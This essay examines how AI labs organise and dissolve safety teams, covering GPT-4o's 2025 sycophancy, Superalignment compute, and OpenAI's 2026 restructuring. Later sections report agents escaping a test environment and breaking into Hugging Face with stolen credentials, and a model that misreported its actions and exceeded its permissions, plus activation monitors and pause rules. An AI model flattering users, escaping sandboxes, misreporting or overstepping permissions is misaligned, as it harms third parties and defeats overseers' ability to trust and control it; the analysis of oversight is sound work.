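OpenAI's worst known failure of this kind occurred in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company acknowledged that this raised safety concerns, including over mental health.

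OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used customers' feedback and its memory of earlier conversations. One change added a reward during reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so these ratings probably made the model more sycophantic. As with the teachers, rewarding something that could be measured reduced a quality that nobody was measuring.

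In its launch review, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests, which could block a release, dealt mostly with users who set out to do harm and with sensitive subjects such as suicide. It then gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of users on the old version. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. One measure in this comparison was thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had also helped to train the model, so the comparison was likely to miss the same faults that the training had missed.

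OpenAI also asks experienced model designers to spend time talking to each new model, a step it calls a "vibe check". Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the launch review measured it. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on a model, but their work was not yet part of the review.

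OpenAI had to weigh good numbers against the unease of a few experts. It decided to launch, a decision it later called wrong. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

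OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy to the launch review, let some users volunteer to try new versions early, and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the user comparison looked good. This last change goes furthest towards solving the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, because a sycophancy test covers only one fault, and the first sign of the next fault that nobody has thought to measure will again be someone's unease.

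The episode gives some support to each side of the debate over separate teams. OpenAI's specialists on emotional reliance had not got their work into the launch review, as supporters of integration would expect. But the testers who thought something was wrong already worked close to the product, and their doubts still didn't stop the launch. OpenAI did not say who made the decision or whom the testers reported to, so it is unclear whether a different reporting line would have helped. The company also didn't say who could block the next launch based only on a sense that something was wrong.

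### The Superalignment team

Two years earlier, OpenAI had tried the opposite approach for its longest-term safety research. *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, announced a new team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company said it had no solution to this problem and that such systems could arrive within the decade. It gave the team four years to solve the core technical challenges.

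Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, co-led the team. They planned to build an automated researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, that could do alignment research on a huge scale. Members of the existing alignment team and people from elsewhere in the company joined them, while other staff kept working on the safety of current products. The team was dedicated to this research and had no launch to prepare, so it came close to the separate job that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend.

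OpenAI also said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Leike wrote at the time that 20% was not a small amount, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

The promise covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the amount would not grow as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI's supply later tripled, 20% of the original amount would be less than 7% of the total. The promise also didn't specify the timing. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, quoted a person familiar with the team who said nobody had ever told its members how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or even 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the compute coming in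 the fourth.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI gave it a much smaller share through the ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra capacity between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

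Other accounts are consistent with this one. OODA Loop relayed a team member's statement that managers often refused requests for just a fraction of the promised compute. A later New Yorker investigation, summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. These figures come largely from people who were unhappy with the company, and OpenAI has not published its own. A share of 1% or 2% in the first year would also have been compatible with the promise if it allowed OpenAI to provide nearly all of the compute in later years. The team didn't last long enough to find out whether the rest would arrive.

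Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or company shares. Employees who left had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested equity if they criticised it. Altman said he had not known about the provision, OpenAI had never used it and the company was changing its paperwork. Still, the clause had made it very expensive to be the one who objected in public, which is the volunteer's role in the volunteer's dilemma.

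In December 2023 the team published a paper on experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising a system smarter than they are. One of Kahn's sources said that the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

### Why the promise failed

Five sources told Kahn that the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a member of OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. He had been the only person on the team with enough influence in the company to argue successfully for its compute. Another source disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

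Under either account, the team had its own leaders and research plan, but other people decided how many experiments it could run. If the first account is right, the team's resources depended on one man's standing with the chief executive, and they shrank when he lost it. If the second is right, even the chief scientist couldn't get the team the resources the company had announced.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model helps explain why a separate job wasn't enough. Superalignment researchers had no launch work to tempt them, but the executives who divided the chips still had to choose between launches and safety research. A vice president of research who gives a thousand chips to the next model can soon point to better test scores and happier customers. If he gives them to research on controlling future systems, he may have nothing to show for years. He faces the same choice as the researcher in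 the forty-hour week, with chips in place of hours. McGrew and Murati may have had good reasons for particular refusals, since any company must choose between experiments, but their incentives favored the next model.

Integration would not obviously have done better. InstructGPT was cheap to train and gave customers something they already wanted, so its researchers could make a business case for it. But nobody could sell a method for controlling a system that did not yet exist. A post-training leader with a product to finish would have had even less reason than a vice president of research to allocate chips to developing such a method.

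A better promise would have specified the number of chip-hours, the type of chip and the amount due each quarter, and named someone outside the research division to check delivery. The team could then have complained about a specific shortfall after three months. Instead, the researchers could not show how far behind the company was, because they didn't know what it owed them.

### Leike's resignation and the company's reply

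In May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI, and Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI told the remaining members of their team, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said it had begun integrating the team's work more deeply with its research teams "weeks ago". If so, OpenAI had decided on the change before the team's two leaders left.

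Leike explained his resignation in posts on X on 17 May. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's main priorities for some time. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" in recent months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. Over the past years, he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman (2024) reported that he ended by urging all of OpenAI's employees to act with the seriousness the technology deserved, and said he was counting on them to change the culture. Leike had led one of the best-known dedicated safety teams in the industry, and he still thought its work depended on the rest of the company.

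Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then published a longer reply for them both. They thanked Leike and said the company was willing to delay a release over safety. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would focus on testing the models it was developing and spend less effort on theories about how to control future ones. The parts of the reply that Kahn and Axios reported did not address Leike's complaint about compute.

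Brockman and Altman's position is reasonable as a view of research methods. Researchers learn a great deal from real models, and a theory about systems that don't exist may turn out to be wrong. But OpenAI had created Superalignment because it expected its existing techniques to fail on much smarter systems. A tight feedback loop helps researchers find faults in today's models, but it may not help them much with faults that appear only in later ones.

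In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the law professor Salib (2024) drew a harsher conclusion from the closure. He argued that disbanding the team was irresponsible, even if opinions inside the company had changed, because OpenAI had called the problem a threat to humanity ten months earlier. He also doubted that the two leaders were just defending an obsolete department, since both could easily have moved to prestigious work on making models more capable. Salib did not discuss OpenAI's claim that the work would continue in other teams. Outsiders can't judge that claim without knowing what the 25 researchers did next and how much compute they had, which neither Kahn nor Axios reported.

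### Who divides the chips now

Brockman described the current arrangement in a Bloomberg podcast that Exame (2026) reported on 14 September. He called allocating compute the hardest problem at OpenAI and said he tried to do as little of it as possible. He said "Mark or Jakob" decided where research compute went, presumably meaning Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. Brockman compared the task to allocating capital, which he preferred to leave to other leaders.

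OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview with Big Technology (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*) that the company would not have enough compute even for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an AI system that can solve hard problems for businesses. Any safety experiment that needs many chips has to compete with both, as well as with the next training run.

Chen and Pachocki are at least well placed to understand what a safety experiment might show, and OpenAI's leaders do sometimes give up output for safety. Brockman said in the Bloomberg podcast that the company had slowed several runs and painfully reworked many of its processes after July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By then the problem had already harmed another company and was obvious without a subtle test. The Superalignment team, by contrast,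 had been asking for chips to study failures that had not yet happened. A researcher who made a similar request today would have to persuade executives who are also responsible for producing OpenAI's next model.

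## What safety staff lose when their group is dissolved

When OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, it moved the remaining researchers to other groups and said their work would continue there. Supporters of integration can fairly point out that such a company still employs the same people with the same knowledge. Critics think it has still lost something, which could be called the team's jurisdiction. A group has jurisdiction over a question when the rest of the organisation accepts the group's right to answer it. Hospital doctors know a good deal about drugs, for example, but many hospitals leave it to a pharmacist to check whether two drugs are safe to give together.

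### Five biologists in five teams

Suppose a biologist who tests whether models can help users with pathogens belongs to a group of five. The company dissolves the group and moves each member to a different development team. All five keep their salaries and still care about the risks from pathogens.

Before the move, any developer who wanted to add biology papers to the training data had to ask the group. Now the company tells developers to consult a specialist, and each developer chooses which one. He soon learns which of the five is most likely to approve a request. The others don't hear about it, so they can't object, and the specialist he asks may not know that a colleague turned down a similar request last month.

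The safety group's leader hired biologists and promoted the ones who did the most careful tests. A post-training leader hires and promotes people who help with post-training, so when his biologist resigns and he has a deadline to meet, he may reasonably prefer to hire an engineer. If a company starts with five biologists, loses one each year and hires no replacements, it has two left after three years, even though no executive decided to cut the work. By then few people will connect the shortage with the reorganisation.

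The group also ran the same tests on every model and kept the results, so it could tell whether the spring model gave more dangerous help than the autumn one. Five people spread across five teams will each adapt the tests to what their own team is building, and their results will soon stop being comparable. The staff also lose their shared memory of old arguments, such as why the group once refused a particular set of data.

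Finally, safety staff lose the ability to object as a group. When the group's leader told executives that the biologists opposed a launch, the executives heard a judgement that five people had already argued over, and no single biologist had to take the blame for the delay. After the move, an objector speaks for herself, often with her own manager in the room. In terms of the volunteer's dilemma, she has more to lose by objecting.

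A company could prevent most of these losses without keeping the group. It could name one of the five as the person who must approve biology data, pay someone to maintain the shared tests, and let the biologists choose each other's replacements. Giving one group jurisdiction also has drawbacks, since Juran's production managers stopped worrying about quality once the inspectors were responsible for it. In a real closure, it therefore matters most whether anyone took over the group's questions.

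### Civic Integrity at Facebook

The largest example is Facebook, now Meta. Its Civic Integrity team had grown to roughly 200 people, who tried to stop people from using the platform to spread political falsehoods, incite violence or interfere in elections. Facebook broke up the team in December 2020, a month after the US presidential election, and moved its members to other teams.

Former members of Facebook's civic integrity team told Time magazine that they had followed an informal oath to serve "the people's interest first, not Facebook's". Their leader, Samidh Chakrabarti, often referred to it. A group can hold its members to that standard, but it would be hard to adopt for a product team's manager, whose job is to serve Facebook's interest.

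Frances Haugen, a product manager on Facebook's Civic Integrity team, kept her job after the team was closed, but she said the closure was when she stopped trusting Facebook to invest what was needed to keep the platform from being dangerous. She copied thousands of pages of internal documents, left in 2021 and went public that October. On *60 Minutes*, she described the company's attitude as relief that the election had passed without riots, so it could now get rid of Civic Integrity. A crowd stormed the US Capitol a few weeks after the closure.

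Two days after the interview, she told a Senate subcommittee that Facebook was a deliberately flat organisation in which nobody had sole responsibility and "the metrics make the decision". Critics of integration similarly fear that if no group is entitled to say a feature is too dangerous, the decision whether to keep it will depend on whatever number the product team already tracks.

Facebook denied disbanding Civic Integrity and said it had integrated the team into a larger central integrity group so that methods developed for elections could help with other subjects, such as health. That is a reasonable plan, particularly in a pandemic, since a technique that slows a false rumour about voting may also work on one about vaccines. The company also said 40,000 people worked on safety and security, and it had kept some emergency election measures in place into 2021.

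Haugen's account doesn't establish that the closure made the attack on the Capitol more likely. An internal Facebook analysis, which BuzzFeed News published in April 2021, found that the company had judged the groups and pages behind the "Stop the Steal" campaign one by one and had been slow to see them as a single movement. Spotting a movement is the sort of task that someone needs to be responsible for. But the campaign began in November, while Civic Integrity still existed, so having a dedicated team had not solved the problem.

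### Responsible AI at Meta

The Information reported in November 2023 that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team. The team, which dated from 2019, looked for problems in how the company trained its AI, including whether the training data was varied enough for a system to work well for different kinds of people. Most members moved to the generative AI product group, which Meta had set up in February 2023, and others moved to the AI infrastructure group.

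Meta said the move would bring the staff closer to the development of its main products, and that they would continue to support responsible-AI work across the company. The main news reports didn't give the team's size, but Business Insider had already reported that layoffs earlier that year had left it "a shell of a team". It also reported that the team had little autonomy and that its proposals went through long negotiations with other groups before anyone acted on them.

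This case supports the view that critics make too much of these closures. If colleagues could ignore the team's answers, the team had little jurisdiction to lose, and its members may have gained influence by joining the group that was building Meta's most important new product. Meta clearly had not abandoned safety work, because within three weeks of the closure it released Purple Llama, a set of free tools for testing and filtering language model output. It did not say whether former members of the team had contributed.

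But the move probably also changed what the specialists worked on. The old team's concern with bias covered the AI that Meta used to rank posts, choose advertisements and remove prohibited content for billions of people. Most of the team's members now belonged to a group building chatbots and image generators. Meta may have had other people checking the older systems, but it did not name anyone to take over the old team's questions about them.

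### AGI Readiness at OpenAI

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team worked on policy and, according to Quartz, advised the company on how ready it and the world were for more advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, had worked on regulation, compute governance and the social effects of language models. In October 2024 he announced that he was leaving and that the team would close.

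Reports of the closure did not give a headcount. ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* reported that the economic researchers, led by Pamela Mishkin and until recently part of the team, would now work under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. The company would split the remaining members among other teams. Brundage wrote that he was working with Joshua Achiam, who was setting up a new Mission Alignment team, to hand over some projects. OpenAI did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment.

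Brundage left because he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, and he did not present his departure as a protest. He planned to start or join a non-profit working on AI policy, and thought outsiders would trust his views more if he no longer worked for the company he was writing about. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI, but added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

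Brundage's reasons for leaving complicate the critics' account. He left to be further from the developers than even a dedicated team inside the company could be, not because of integration. OpenAI could have appointed a new leader when he resigned, but it closed the team instead, which shows how much a group's jurisdiction can depend on one person. Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* reported that in his farewell he urged employees to speak their minds and raise concerns inside the company. That is sensible advice, but individuals would be doing what a group had done as part of its job.

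The best evidence of what staff lost in the closure came about a month later from Rosie Campbell, who had been on the team. Over almost three and a half years at OpenAI, she had worked on tests for dangerous capabilities, how to govern AI systems that act on their own, and whether an AI system might be sentient. In her farewell message, she thanked the company for supporting "neglected, slightly weird" policy research. But with Brundage gone and the team dissolved, she wrote that she couldn't see a place to continue this kind of work there, and she thought she could do more outside the company.

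The company had not dismissed Campbell and was moving people like her to other teams, but each of those teams already had a purpose. A product policy team needs someone who can write rules for the next release and has little reason to pay for research on sentience. When a group dissolves, unusual subjects are the most likely to disappear because no other team wants them.

The economists did better. They moved together, kept working on the same subject and gained a leader with a senior title. In 2025 Chatterji and colleagues published a large study of how people use ChatGPT. But Wired reported that December that some economic researchers had left amid complaints that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish unwelcome findings about AI's effect on jobs. OpenAI said it had expanded the scope of the work.

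### Mission Alignment at OpenAI

The Mission Alignment team, which took on some of Brundage's projects, lasted about 16 months. Altman had announced on 25 September 2024 that Achiam would lead it. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams in recent weeks. Achiam became OpenAI's "chief futurist".

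Reports differed on what the team had done. Some made it sound like a group of technical researchers. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) described the team's purpose in terms of the company's AI models, and Data Phoenix connected it with "safe and trustworthy AI development". But Data Phoenix also quoted OpenAI, which called the team "a support function" that explained the company's mission and the effects of AI to staff and the public.

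OpenAI's earlier publications support that description. When OpenAI (2025) posted a public discussion with Achiam that October, his biography said he helped the organisation with "defining and evangelizing the mission". The host mentioned his team's work with philanthropists, university staff and members of OpenAI's online forum. Another team with a similar name did the safety research. OpenAI's advertisement for that team, *Researcher, Alignment* (2024), described the goal as making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". A job board dated its copy 27 August 2024, about a month before Altman announced Achiam's team.

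OpenAI's Mission Alignment team mainly did communication and outreach, so closing it did not remove a group of technical safety researchers. Its name can mislead people into listing it beside Superalignment as the second alignment team that OpenAI dissolved.

The team's work went beyond publicity, however. In a talk that OpenAI (2026) posted online, Achiam said that as head of mission alignment he had studied how AI might affect international security and what new kinds of risk might fall outside existing safety frameworks. Almost by definition, nobody else in the company has to examine a risk that no framework covers. OpenAI said the members would do similar work in other roles, which it did not disclose, and attributed the change to routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company.

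Achiam's new post left him free to think about almost anything. In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, he said that he and Jason Pruet, a physicist who had worked at the US national laboratories, would study how the world would change in response to AI. In his talk, he said a good week consisted of reading, writing and speaking to experts. He also liked to join the company's discussions about how its technology would appear in the world, to "give my two cents" and argue for the public interest.

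Colleagues have to bring questions to somebody with jurisdiction and wait for his answer. Achiam had more than eight years at OpenAI and a grand title, and his colleagues may well have listened to him, but his description makes the job sound like that of a respected adviser who offers opinions. He had left OpenAI by the middle of August 2026, about six months after taking the post, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

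### What outsiders can check

OpenAI is right that fast-growing companies reorganise all the time, but it is hard to test whether they treat safety groups worse than others. Critics would need to know how often companies also dissolve sales, design and infrastructure teams, and no AI company publishes those figures. The press is also more likely to report the closure of a seven-person safety team than that of a seven-person billing team, so outsiders hear about an unrepresentative sample.

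Departures are easier to count, and they can show that a subject has lost its specialists. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He thought the others had been "individually giving up", without coordination. His figures are a former employee's estimate, and most of those people left before the AGI Readiness team closed, so its closure can't explain their departures.

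People also leave for many reasons at once. In August 2026 OpenAI lost Achiam, the head of safety systems, and its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who had been there for less than a year. The chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer were leaving at about the same time. One of Axios' sources called the departures an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders, and another tied them to the company's plans to sell more to businesses. When commercial executives leave too, safety departures are weak evidence that the company cares less about safety.

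Published research is another sign, but the effect of closing a team can take time to show up there. In June 2024, a few weeks after closing the Superalignment team, OpenAI released a well-known paper on finding recognisable concepts inside a language model. Its co-authors included Sutskever and Leike, who had already resigned. Because a company can keep publishing a dissolved team's work for months, it is more useful to look at what it publishes on the same subject a year or two later. Even that comparison would miss a decline in private advice, which was much of the work of policy teams such as AGI Readiness.

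The most useful thing to look for is a named owner, because it bears directly on jurisdiction. When the economists moved, it was clear that Chatterji was now responsible for their subject. OpenAI named no one for the rest of AGI Readiness's questions, and Meta named no one for the Responsible AI team's. Job advertisements can also offer signs. In *Research Program Manager, Alignment*, OpenAI's Alignment team advertised for people to carry out "important alignment and safety priorities that don't otherwise have an owner". The team attributes this need to its changing priorities, not to a reorganisation, but the advertisement is evidence that important safety work at OpenAI can lack an owner even when a dedicated alignment team exists.

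A company can also create a new team to do similar work. In June 2026 Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, announced in *That Untravell'd World* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) that he would lead a small new team at OpenAI called Strategic Futures. Its subjects include catastrophic risk, AI systems that improve themselves, the effect of AI on jobs, and how OpenAI governs itself. Much of this resembles the work of AGI Readiness, which had closed 20 months earlier. Ball was to report to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and work closely with the technical staff.

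Both sides of the debate can cite the new team as evidence. OpenAI evidently decided that some of these questions needed a group of their own, as critics of the earlier closure had said. The team's creation also shows that a company can rebuild a function it closed, with a different leader and a clearer mandate. But Ball had to start with new staff and new relationships, after Brundage, Campbell and then many of their former colleagues on safety had left. Outsiders can't tell who, if anyone, handled the questions in between.

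The loss that critics worry about most is the hardest to observe. If a developer consults the most lenient of five biologists, or none of them, it won't show up in a paper or a resignation letter. The company's executives may not know either, because the group that would have noticed no longer exists. They could find out by listing the questions a team answers before they dissolve it, assigning a person to each question, and checking a year later how many people had asked that person and what they were told. Neither Meta nor OpenAI published such a list for any of these four teams.

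## Objecting from inside the research organisation: OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under an executive who is also responsible for research. By early October, it had halted training twice, called off a launch and fired three safety researchers. This reorganisation is easier for outsiders to follow than the dissolution of a small team, after which they seldom learn what happens the next time a former member wants to object.

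### Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

Mark Chen, the chief research officer, announced the merger in a memo to staff, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who took the new title of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems for two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became the interim head. Chen wrote that safety work should help shape "key model, product and launch decisions".

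The journalist Jackson Chen (2026) reported the merger on 11 July in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, before OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The merger happened shortly before that accident, so it was not a response to it. We can't treat Heidecke's departure as a protest because The Next Web did not report his reasons.

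OpenAI kept its safety staff together under their own leader, Jain, who now reports to Glaese, an executive also responsible for research. The events of 2026 are therefore evidence about a safety group under a research executive, and not much evidence about specialists scattered among product teams. Critics of the merger think such a group has less power to delay or block a product than one that reports separately. A supporter could reply that Glaese has authority over both safety and research, so once her safety staff convince her, she can stop the research herself. A separate safety chief would have to persuade the head of research or appeal to the chief executive.

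Launch decisions follow another chain, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out for models that could cause severe harm. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

Suppose the testers find that a new model gives real help with a pathogen and that the filter misses one dangerous request in fifty. The advisory group can recommend a delay until the filter improves. The leadership can release the model anyway, and then only the board, which appoints the leadership, can overrule it. Directors who remember the staff revolt after the board dismissed Altman in 2023 may hesitate to reverse a launch over one missed request in fifty.

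The advisory group's own independence is hard to judge. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter, that the company had put all safety governance under the group. Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, chaired it, and the chair would rotate every year to combine experience with fresh views. But a rotating chair also knows that she will soon need a job from the people whose launches she is reviewing. The framework did not name the other members, so outsiders couldn't tell how many of them also ran research or product teams.

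The board committee has become more independent since OpenAI created it in May 2024. Its original members included Altman and several of the company's technical leaders. That September, OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it and that Altman had left. But the committee still learns about models mainly from the company, so it may approve most proposals on trust, like the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model.

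### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to prevent it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and given its work on biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams. An update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson's denial, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Next Web had first repeated the report without asking OpenAI, and acknowledged that it should have asked. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when the update appeared. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) also reported the denial.

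The two accounts overlap a good deal, since both describe senior people who each take charge of one subject. OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) had committed the company to tracking these three kinds of capability, so each tracked risk has someone responsible for it, although OpenAI did not name the three people. Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic in February to run the team, stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of self-improving AI systems.

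The dispute is therefore partly about whether three leaders who share a boss are a team. This matters if a danger spans their subjects. A model might be slightly better than the last one at planning an experiment, breaking into a laboratory's computers and working unsupervised. Each leader could reasonably find the result in her own subject tolerable. Somebody has to consider what the model could do with all three abilities together, and according to OpenAI that person is Jain, who also runs the rest of the company's safety work. In The Next Web's view, the company had lost the one team that looked at all the risks together.

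The change may also have been smaller than the headlines suggested. An OpenAI spokesperson had told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams already shared the preparedness work. The team's leadership had been unstable too. Aleksander Mądry, its first head, lost the post in July 2024, his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down the following spring, and Scandinaro lasted about five months. None of them stayed long enough to build up the kind of knowledge that Huising's health physicists had.

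The Next Web also gave the case for splitting up a central team: managers may file its warnings without acting on them, and specialists do better work beside the engineers. But OpenAI previously had a named team that people inside and outside the company could hold responsible for an assessment. An outsider asking in 2027 why nobody spotted a biological risk could go to Jain, but would not know whom else to ask.

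### The August pause

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. They were looking for information they needed for a task, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate.

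OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed the blocked work item by item to decide what could safely resume. On 7 August it determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level of cyber capability under OpenAI's framework. By 18 August, when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold.

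Glaese, who by then led both research and safety, defended the delay to the press. She said researchers would have to wait as long as it took to bring their training runs up to the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. This is the best evidence for giving one person both jobs, because she held up researchers she was responsible for, at what OpenAI called great cost to its frontier research, without first having to negotiate with a rival department. OpenAI also moved its safety and alignment experiments to the new secure systems before other work.

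The company then changed how it responds to alarms. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

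This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. By contrast, the intern in Ali and colleagues' study had to prove that a safeguard would be worthwhile before anyone would add it. A junior engineer at OpenAI who can't explain an alarm at three in the morning only has to point out that the half hour is up, rather than win an argument with the owner of the training run. The system also needs substantial computing power, which OpenAI estimated at roughly 20% of what the monitored models used.

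It is less clear that the August pause required any employee to object. OpenAI named two causes, the breach and the evidence about Astra's cyber skills. The breach was an attack on another company, which no executive could explain away. The evidence was a test result that crossed a threshold in the company's framework, which requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, whatever the plans for release. The staff who ran the cyber tests did matter, but they had much less need to object because the company had written that rule in advance.

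### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released Astra to customers in September as GPT-6 Astra. It planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. On 28 September, the day before its developer conference, the company confirmed that it would not do so, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

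OpenAI had found more deceptive behaviour in the new model than in its predecessor. In some tests, the new model didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task it had permission to do without checking back (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*), and sometimes tried to use outside tools even when that could create a safety risk. Jain said the model was less prone to "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard, but told reporters that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off, and in this case the gain in persistence was not enough.

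The same change could have caused both the new model's improvement and its faults. A model that doesn't give up easily is more useful, but it is also more likely to look for ways around restrictions. This is a guess, since OpenAI didn't explain the cause. If it is right, usefulness and safety were in conflict here, unlike in InstructGPT and Constitutional AI.

OpenAI gave up a launch that was weeks away, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public and competing hard with Anthropic. A safety executive announced that customers would not get a more persistent model they had been expecting.

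According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, OpenAI abandoned the launch after researchers flagged problems during testing, but the public record doesn't show whether anyone had to fight for this decision. OpenAI has not said whether the recommendation came from Jain or the Safety Advisory Group, who made the final decision, or whether any executive argued for a release. If everyone agreed, the episode shows that the tests worked, but not what would have happened to an objector whom the leadership disagreed with. The product managers may well have agreed, because some of the faults were commercial ones. A business that gives a model access to its files wants a truthful account of what the model did there.

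OpenAI's testers had measurements of the fault in 2026, whereas with the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 they had only a feeling that something was wrong. After that earlier mistake, OpenAI promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and in 2026 it kept the promise. But it made the promise more than a year before the merger, so we can't give the new reporting line much of the credit.

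### The breach, outside pressure and the staff

Three forces were pushing OpenAI towards caution in the same few months, which makes it difficult to say how much its own staff achieved.

The breach was probably the strongest influence on OpenAI's decisions in August. It led to the first restrictions, before OpenAI had reached its judgement about Astra, and OpenAI listed it first in its explanation. The company maintained, however, that its new measures were not solely a response to the breach, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's cyber tests support this, because they would have found the same skills in Astra even if the agents had never reached Hugging Face. Without the breach, though, OpenAI might have added safeguards to Astra alone and left the rest of its research running.

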